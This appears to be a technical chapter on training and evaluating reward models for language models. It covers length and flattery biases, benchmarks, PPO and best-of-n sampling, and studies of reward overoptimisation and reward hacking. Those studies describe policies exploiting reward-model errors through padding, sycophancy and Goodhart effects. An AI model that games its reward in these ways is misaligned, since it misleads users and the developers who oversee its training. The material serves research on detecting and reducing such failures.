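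### Repairing a biased reward model

Some biases can be reduced after training. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal state over padded correct answers and subtracted the average over concise ones, which gave a direction *p* associated with padding. They then removed that direction from the state *h* before computing the score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For the 2023 model, this lowered the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on flattery because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm.

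*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward model's score from a list of named behaviours, each with a learned weight, so that the weights can be constrained in advance. The reward model learned a positive weight for flattery when it was trained on an AI model's judgements under a written constitution, even though the constitution discourages flattery. Forcing the weights of undesirable behaviours to be zero or negative made the scores less sensitive to the user's stated opinion. This constraint only works for behaviours on the list.

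Removing one shortcut can also push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. The responses got shorter, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the length penalty. The team reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere.

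When good answers in the dataset also tend to be long, a reward model can fit the labels by rewarding either correctness or length. More comparisons of the same kind would not prevent this shortcut learning. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data. Developers need pairs in which the longer answer is not the better one, such as a long wrong answer and a short correct one.

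### One score for many people

A reward model must give each response the same score for every user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that this serves an average user who may not exist. In her example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two styles is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which describes the split accurately. But if the reference model uses each style half the time and beta is 0.1, the best policy for that reward gives direct answers 98% of the time. A user in the minority on several such questions gets a model that suits them badly on every one.

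The score also doesn't show whether annotators disagree. Two styles get equal scores if nobody cares which one the model uses, but also if half of the annotators strongly want one and half the other, so a developer could not distinguish these cases by looking at the reward model.

Some combinations of preferences do not fit any set of scores. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry loss gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on pairs that divide two to one. Gârbacea cites research that found such cycles in pooled human preferences.

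Collecting more labels would let developers measure these splits more precisely, but the splits still would not fit a single score. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that binary preferences alone cannot identify a mixture of several reward functions, so more anonymous labels would not even reveal the separate groups. Developers would at least need to know who made each judgement, or something about the context.

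Gârbacea proposes personalising reward models, for instance by splitting the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to each user. She cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. This result shows that knowing the user helps, but it is not a direct test of personalised reward models. She acknowledges that personalisation can create filter bubbles and make manipulation easier, and she would keep the same safety limits for everyone. Giving each user what they prefer is easiest to defend on matters of style, and harder where people disagree about facts or about harm to others.

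### How much better the winner was

Developers who want to use the strength of a preference need graded labels, because more binary labels would not recover it. Repeated judgements of the same pair show only how often each response wins. If everyone finds one response slightly better, it wins every time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the two an enormous difference in reward.

Meta's Llama 2 used the grades to set a margin *m* that the gap had to exceed:

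$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

With a gap of 0.8 and no margin, the loss is 0.37. If the labeller called the winner "significantly better" and the developer set *m* to 3 for that grade, the loss rises to 2.31, and training pushes the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the team saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling up. Other developers multiply the loss by 3 for a strong preference, or treat a weak one as a 65% chance that the winner is better instead of a certainty. Developers have to choose all these numbers by hand.

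*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposed an ordinal loss that divides the possible gaps between two responses' scores into bands, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries from the data along with the scores. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, then for a gap of 0.8 the model gives that grade a probability of σ(1.5 − 0.8) − σ(0.5 − 0.8), or 24%, and divides the rest among the other grades. Training raises the probability of the grade the labeller chose.

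On one dataset, the ordinal loss cut the number of wrongly ranked benchmark pairs from 433 with the plain Bradley–Terry loss to 282. The average score gap on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which the team takes to mean that the remaining mistakes were much less confident. The smaller gap may overstate the improvement, because the method's penalty for large boundaries may also keep all the scores closer together.

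The advantage over the hand-set methods was less consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark, and the best version of their loss had the highest average in 7 of them. It was better at predicting the grades themselves, coming within one level of the labeller's answer on 72.5% of test pairs. The best older method did so on 48.7%, even after the team fitted boundaries to its scores. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did not noticeably lower the new loss's benchmark results.

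### Responses unlike the training pairs

The comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a policy might write. Casper and colleagues warn that reward models generalise poorly beyond their training data, and that optimisation drives the policy towards the responses where the scores are least reliable. They also cite experiments in which a learned reward from a successful training run failed to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent makes mistakes that the original agent had already stopped making by the time people judged it.

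More comparisons of the old responses would do little to fix this problem. Labels on the policy's latest responses help more, as early experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, but they go out of date as the policy changes. Collecting them too often wastes labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move toward responses that the reward model can't score reliably. Casper and colleagues suggest training several reward models and looking for responses that they score differently. This would catch errors specific to one model, but probably not a shortcut that all of them had learned from the same data.

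Fresh labels can also arrive too late to correct a reward model that overrates a feature. The policy produces more of that feature, so each new batch contains fewer responses without it. Once there are none, labellers can no longer make the comparisons that would correct the score.

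## Testing a reward model before using it

A reward model's scores can't be checked against correct ones, as a maths model's answers can, because nobody knows a response's true score and the people whose preferences the model should reflect often disagree. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), in 46% of the examples in MultiPref, at least one annotator preferred the first response while another preferred the second. Annotators agreed more about harmlessness, with fully consistent judgements on 87% of examples.

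Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence: accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration, benchmark scores, and the quality of a policy trained on the reward model.

### What each measure can reveal

Developers measure held-out accuracy by setting some comparisons aside before training and counting how often the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The test takes little compute and exposes overfitting. But label noise limits the accuracy a model can reach, so 73% might be close to the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another. The test also misses shortcuts, such as favouring long answers, that work equally well on the held-out pairs.

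Calibration depends on the size of the gap between two scores, but accuracy does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.85 means a 70% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The reward model is well calibrated if people prefer that response in about 70% of such pairs. Doubling every score would leave accuracy unchanged but raise the predicted chance from 70% to 85%. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair and be perfectly calibrated but useless. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, although the link was imperfect.

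Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same questions, often with answers that are plainly right or wrong. The first, *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Because the questions are public, they can end up in training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

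The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and judge the policy's responses. This takes a lot of compute, and the result also depends on the starting policy, beta and the length of training, so a poor outcome does not show what went wrong. Best-of-*n* sampling takes less compute. A language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This shows how well the reward model picks from ordinary responses, but not what happens when training pushes a policy towards unusual ones.

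*PoEM* (2026) tries to predict the result of training on a reward model without doing the training, by combining policies already trained on other reward models. On 325 of 347 prompts for one Skywork model, a combination of five policies trained on smaller related models came closer to the real result than a second training run did. This worked because the smaller models' scores were very similar to the larger model's. The scores of nine less closely related reward models were much less similar to the larger model's.

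### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts for *RewardBench 2*. About 70% were unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and the team checked for overlap with twenty common language model tests. In most domains, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, instead of the 50% expected when choosing between two responses. The overall score is the average of six domains. The last column shows the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the 2025 table.

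| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad responses | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should refuse | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
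| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | 81.2% |

The ties domain tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, "red" and "green" are both correct. The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the correct colours. Otherwise, training might push the policy harder towards one particular colour than towards a correct answer.

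Software can check whether a response breaks a rule about letters, but factual accuracy is harder to check. Malik and colleagues kept only the factuality examples on which two AI models agreed, discarding about 30%, and spot-checked the ones they kept. Errors that both AI models missed could remain.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the second RewardBench than on the first, partly because of the format. One of the team's own reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 89% on the first benchmark and about 73% on the second. A model with an 89% chance of ranking the good response above each of three bad ones would rank it first 0.89³, or about 70%, of the time if the comparisons were independent. Real comparisons are not independent, but the calculation shows that a 20-point drop doesn't have to mean the questions are much harder. Malik and colleagues also found that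 scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which may be a sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

The top model averaged 84.1%, and *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed it among the strongest in June 2026. But averages can hide large differences between categories. The judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which scores responses against learned written criteria, beat a Skywork reward model on precise instructions (81.9% to 64.1%) but lost to it on safety (72.4% to 96.7%).

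Most newer benchmarks are specialised. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers responses that mix text and images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria, and reports that its scores are more closely linked to best-of-*n* and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Long-form RewardBench, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), varies the length of a document and the position of an error within it.

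### Good at choosing, less good at training

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. A Tülu 3 SFT model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The team used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got too many answers right, which left too little difference between good and bad selections. The benchmark scores may therefore be less predictive of best-of-*n* results when a strong model writes the responses.

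The link may also be weaker in unfamiliar subjects. *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-*n* results in counselling conversations, though that estimate is uncertain.

The results were different with PPO. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Each cell below gives the range within a group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

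| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tülu, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, with training prompts from elsewhere | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

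The benchmark identified the sabotaged reward models, but it did little to rank the usable ones. In the first group, reward models 19 points apart on RewardBench 2 gave almost the same results after PPO. The Llama-based models had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, yet barely improved the policy. Across the 14 reward models without reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. That figure depends heavily on which models the team included, but it shows that a reward model with a higher benchmark score can produce a worse policy.

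Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same line of models as the policy. The Llama-based reward models were closely related to the policy, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained with a smaller KL penalty. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were trained from, although they did not establish that this caused the poor PPO results. All the runs used a single starting policy, so the size of the effect could differ with other policies. They advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

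Other papers report similar mismatches. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the first RewardBench and their RLHF results. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares ArmoRM, which scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2, with FsfairX, which scored 62.9. After RLHF from the same starting model, the policy trained with the lower-scoring FsfairX did slightly better on both of the team's tests. Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. For these, *R-Align* (2026) found that benchmark accuracy predicted RLHF results only weakly, while a measure that also considered whether the reasons were sound predicted them much better.

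### How an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the policy's average. If all the responses a policy is likely to write have nearly equal scores, they are all close to the average, and the policy hardly changes.

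The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score *r̄* for that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big]$$

Two hypothetical reward models score four answers to the wine question on a scale from 0 to 1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second model's scores are close together because it gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy almost never writes. The policy starts with a 25% chance of writing each answer.

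| Answer | Wide gaps: score | Chance after one step | Narrow gaps: score | Chance after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot, then soak in cold water and detergent | 0.90 | 27.5% | 0.92 | 25.1% |
| Soak in cold water | 0.70 | 26.2% | 0.91 | 25.1% |
| Cover with salt and leave | 0.30 | 23.7% | 0.89 | 24.9% |
| Wash hot | 0.10 | 22.6% | 0.88 | 24.9% |

The step used here multiplies each answer's probability by its score minus the average, and adds the result to the logarithm of that probability. It then rescales the four probabilities to total 100%. It leaves out the KL penalty. The variance is 0.1 for the first model and 0.00025 for the second. Both models are perfectly accurate, but the second needs about 20 steps to move the policy as far as the first does in one.

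Multiplying the second model's scores by 20 would fix the problem on this prompt, but it would also widen the gaps on every other prompt, even where they were already wide. Variances are comparable only when the reward models share an overall scale, so Razin and colleagues normalised the scores first. Best-of-four sampling would pick the same answer with either model, since both rank it first.

Razin and colleagues proved that when the variance is low, a policy needs at least a certain amount of time to improve. Other things being equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. They also proved that a policy can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

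To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM's scores to stand in for what people really want. One reward model ranked every response exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on responses from an existing dataset. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one designed to have closely spaced scores.

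Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With an inaccurate reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's scores the most, but did not produce the best policy because the model was inaccurate.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed that some scoring mistakes help. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer and very rarely an excellent one. Correct scores can first draw it towards the mediocre answer, where it may get stuck for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this. The team designed a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm, and tested it on 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary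 accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Checks to run before optimisation

No single score can clear a reward model for use, but a few cheap checks can catch specific failures before an expensive training run.

- Compare responses of similar length, then pairs in which the better response is much shorter or much longer. A large difference in accuracy reveals a length shortcut, in either direction. The same approach works for style. RM-Bench, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes, includes pairs in which the worse response looks more polished. In figures reproduced by *Patterning in Practice* (2026), one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 88.9% on the easy pairs to 42.1% on the hard ones, while a newer Skywork model fell only from 97.6% to 93.5%.
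- Paraphrase responses without changing their meaning and score them again. Large changes show that the reward model is reacting to wording. The reWordBench benchmark tests this with paraphrases and typos. What counts as large depends on the usual gaps: a shift of 0.02 would reorder the narrow scores in the wine example but not the wide ones.
- Retrain the reward model with another random seed and look for responses that the two versions rank differently. These are cases where the score depends on chance because the comparisons did not settle it. Retraining also shows how much of a lead on a benchmark could be luck. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with identical recipes, and the scores within each pair differ by about a point.
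- Sample several responses per prompt from the actual policy, have people compare some of them, and measure both accuracy and the spread of the scores. Poor accuracy warns that training may reward the wrong things, and a tiny spread warns that it may be slow. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on an existing dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the policy.

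## Optimising a language model against a learned reward

A developer can use a reward model to choose among a policy's responses, as in best-of-*n* sampling, or to train the policy to write different ones, as in PPO. Both methods reliably raise the reward model's score, but whether people prefer the resulting responses depends on how strongly the developer optimises for that score.

### Best-of-n sampling

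Best-of-*n* sampling keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so there is no training to tune, but every answer requires *n* generations.

Selection still changes the distribution of responses that users see, and the KL divergence measures by how much. Let *u* be the share of the model's possible responses that score below a given response. For one random response, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its probability density is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the divergence:

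$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, regardless of which responses the reward model favours. This formula assumes that no two responses tie. In general it is an upper bound, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) presents it as one.

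Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) generated and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of GPU time and reached only 8.4 nats.

A developer can fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses so that the deployed model doesn't have to generate *n* responses per answer. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). One version, trained only on samples from the version before it, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

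### How PPO works

PPO changes the policy in many small steps and scores new responses at each one. It normally keeps four networks in memory:

| Network | What it does | Does PPO train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts, at each token, the reward the response will end up with | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores the finished response | No |
| Reference model | Gives each token's original probability, for the KL penalty | No |

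One iteration runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty, estimated from that response.
3. The value model's predictions help to divide the credit among tokens. If the predicted reward for the wine answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the words "cold water", those words get credit for the increase. This credit is called the advantage, and it is negative for tokens that made the outcome worse than predicted.
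4. The program adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also trains the value model to predict the rewards more accurately.
5. The updated policy writes a new batch of responses.

The advantages are noisy estimates, so a large update could damage the policy. PPO limits each update with a clipped objective. For a token with advantage *A*, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

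$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Llama 2 used an ε of 0.2. With that value, if a token had a 30% chance when the policy generated it and its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the chance passes 36%. The clip limits how far the policy moves from one batch to the next, but over hundreds of batches the policy can still move far from the reference model it started from, and only the KL penalty pulls it back.

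Four networks take a lot of memory, especially the two in training. In a common setup, a frozen network needs 2 bytes per parameter, while a network in training needs about 16 because it also requires gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. With 7 billion parameters each, the four networks need about 252 gigabytes, before counting the text they process. Llama 2 had a fifth network, since Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score when the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15.

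Generating responses adds to the training time. Meta's team had split the largest model's weights across many chips, which made generation about 20 times slower until they gathered the weights on each machine beforehand. Each iteration with the 70-billion-parameter model then took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took 18 to 37 hours.

The developer also has to choose beta, ε, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of updates per batch and when to stop, and these choices interact. Meta rescaled the reward scores to balance them against the KL penalty, and used a beta of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists reward-model fitting, sampling, credit assignment and variance control among the complications that remain even with clipping.

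Even when carefully tuned, PPO is inefficient by at least one measure. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the highest average score that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, and estimated this limit from the starting model's samples. In tests on summarising and safety, best-of-*n* stayed close to the limit, but at high divergence it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed model. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO without a value model) fell well below the limit, even after an extensive search for good settings. The team scored responses with the same reward model they were optimising, so the results show how efficiently each method raises that score, not how good the responses are.

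### How optimisation finds the errors

Selecting the responses that a reward model scores highest favours overrated responses as well as good ones. Suppose that one in 200 of a policy's responses contains a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all the others. The flaw would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy on held-out pairs. But picking the highest-scoring of 4 samples (best-of-4) would return a flawed response 2% of the time, best-of-148 would do so 52% of the time, and best-of-1,000 more than 99% of the time.

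Training against the score has the same effect. If the reward model overrates a response by an amount *e*, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by exp(*e*/beta). An error of half a point multiplies the odds by 2.7 when beta is 0.5, and by about 150 when beta is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the resulting loss of true quality and found that it depends on the same exponential.

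The errors also become harder to predict as the policy moves away from the labelled responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same labels, varying only the random seeds. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, were all about 71% accurate on held-out pairs of Reddit summaries. Yet when scoring 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first more than half the time. When the team trained policies with PPO, the reward models disagreed more as training went on, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

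Overoptimisation means pushing the learned score so far that true quality stops improving or falls. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward and whatever stands in for true quality the gold reward. Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it occurs across model sizes and training methods, including methods with no separate reward model.

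### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

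The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

In each curve, the first coefficient sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and the second sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The coefficients for the two methods are separate. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b*. Taking *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 as an illustration gives these values:

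| *n* | KL (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 0.83 |

Four samples give almost two-thirds of the best possible gain. Using 8,192 samples instead of 148 takes 55 times as much computation and loses 17% of the gain.

The team chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it with *n* up to 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well. The PPO curve has an infinite slope at the origin, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

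Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. The coefficients that describe the decline shrank smoothly as proxy size increased, so the team could predict the peak score for a given size. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a much better score.

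The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so a developer can infer little about a safe KL budget for one method from a safe budget for the other. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

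Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the other training settings.

They attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error. One is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the true scores have a variance of 1 and independent noise adds 0.5, each extra point of proxy score comes with only 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, points of true quality on average. This noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make true quality fall. The fall comes from the second kind of error, which occurs on responses unlike the training data, where a pattern the proxy learned no longer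 holds. For instance, longer answers may be better among the labelled responses, but an answer ten times longer than any of them probably isn't better.

### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

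$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the optimisation budget and the number of comparisons limits how much the policy can improve. If the budget is small, the policy cannot move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. Moving the policy further brings no benefit when there are few comparisons, and it risks overoptimisation.

The proof treats the true scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within *K* nats of one that ignores the scores can gain at most σ√(2*K*). The number of comparisons also limits the gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and give no information about the rest, so no method can do better than choosing the best of those 2*M*. The highest of *N* normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln *N*), which explains the logarithm in the law. To show that a policy can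 come close to these limits, the team compared every pair among about √(2*M*) responses and chose from the top of the ranking. Since the logarithm of √*M* is half that of *M*, this achieves the same growth with a smaller constant. Noisy labels change only the constant in the law.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each reached using best-of-*n* with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fits of the proposed law fell to around 95%.

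Plain ln *M* fitted almost as well as its square root, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because ln *M* only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. There is strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth and weaker evidence for the square root, which fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when labels were noiseless.

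Under this law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the leading term by √(12.6/8.0), an increase of about 25%. The matching KL budget grows by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A hundredfold increase in labelling costs therefore produces a modest improvement if nothing else about the data changes.

The results may also depend on how the team added data. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. A dataset of 300,000 different prompts with one pair each might follow a different curve. The proof also leaves out a reward model's ability to generalise to responses nobody compared. The experiments tested the proxies only on new prompts, so the good fit supports the shape of the law more than the explanation for it.

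Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used a language model as their gold standard instead of human labels. In each study a second language model approximates the first, and the two may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup also misses the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

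### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model makes different errors, the others should not overrate a response that one overrates. Suppose five reward models score a flawed answer 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and all five score a sound answer 0.6. The flawed answer has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.6. It ranks below the sound answer if the developer uses the lowest score, 0.3, or subtracts half the variance from the average, which gives 0.49. Both rules penalise disagreement between the models. The lowest score is meaningful only if the models share a zero point for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

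Coste and colleagues tested all three rules using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small reward models trained with different seeds. With best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, the advantage grew to about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. These percentages are for the end of optimisation, when gold scores for the single models had already passed their peaks, so the advantage would be smaller if optimisation against a single model stopped at the right time.

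With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. A fifth ensemble member added little to the first four.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preference data. They compared reward models that shared a pretrained network with ones whose networks they had pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-*n*, a larger reward model preferred the output to the SFT model's this often:

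| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five, sharing a pretrained network | 87.3% |
| Five, pretrained separately | 90.0% |

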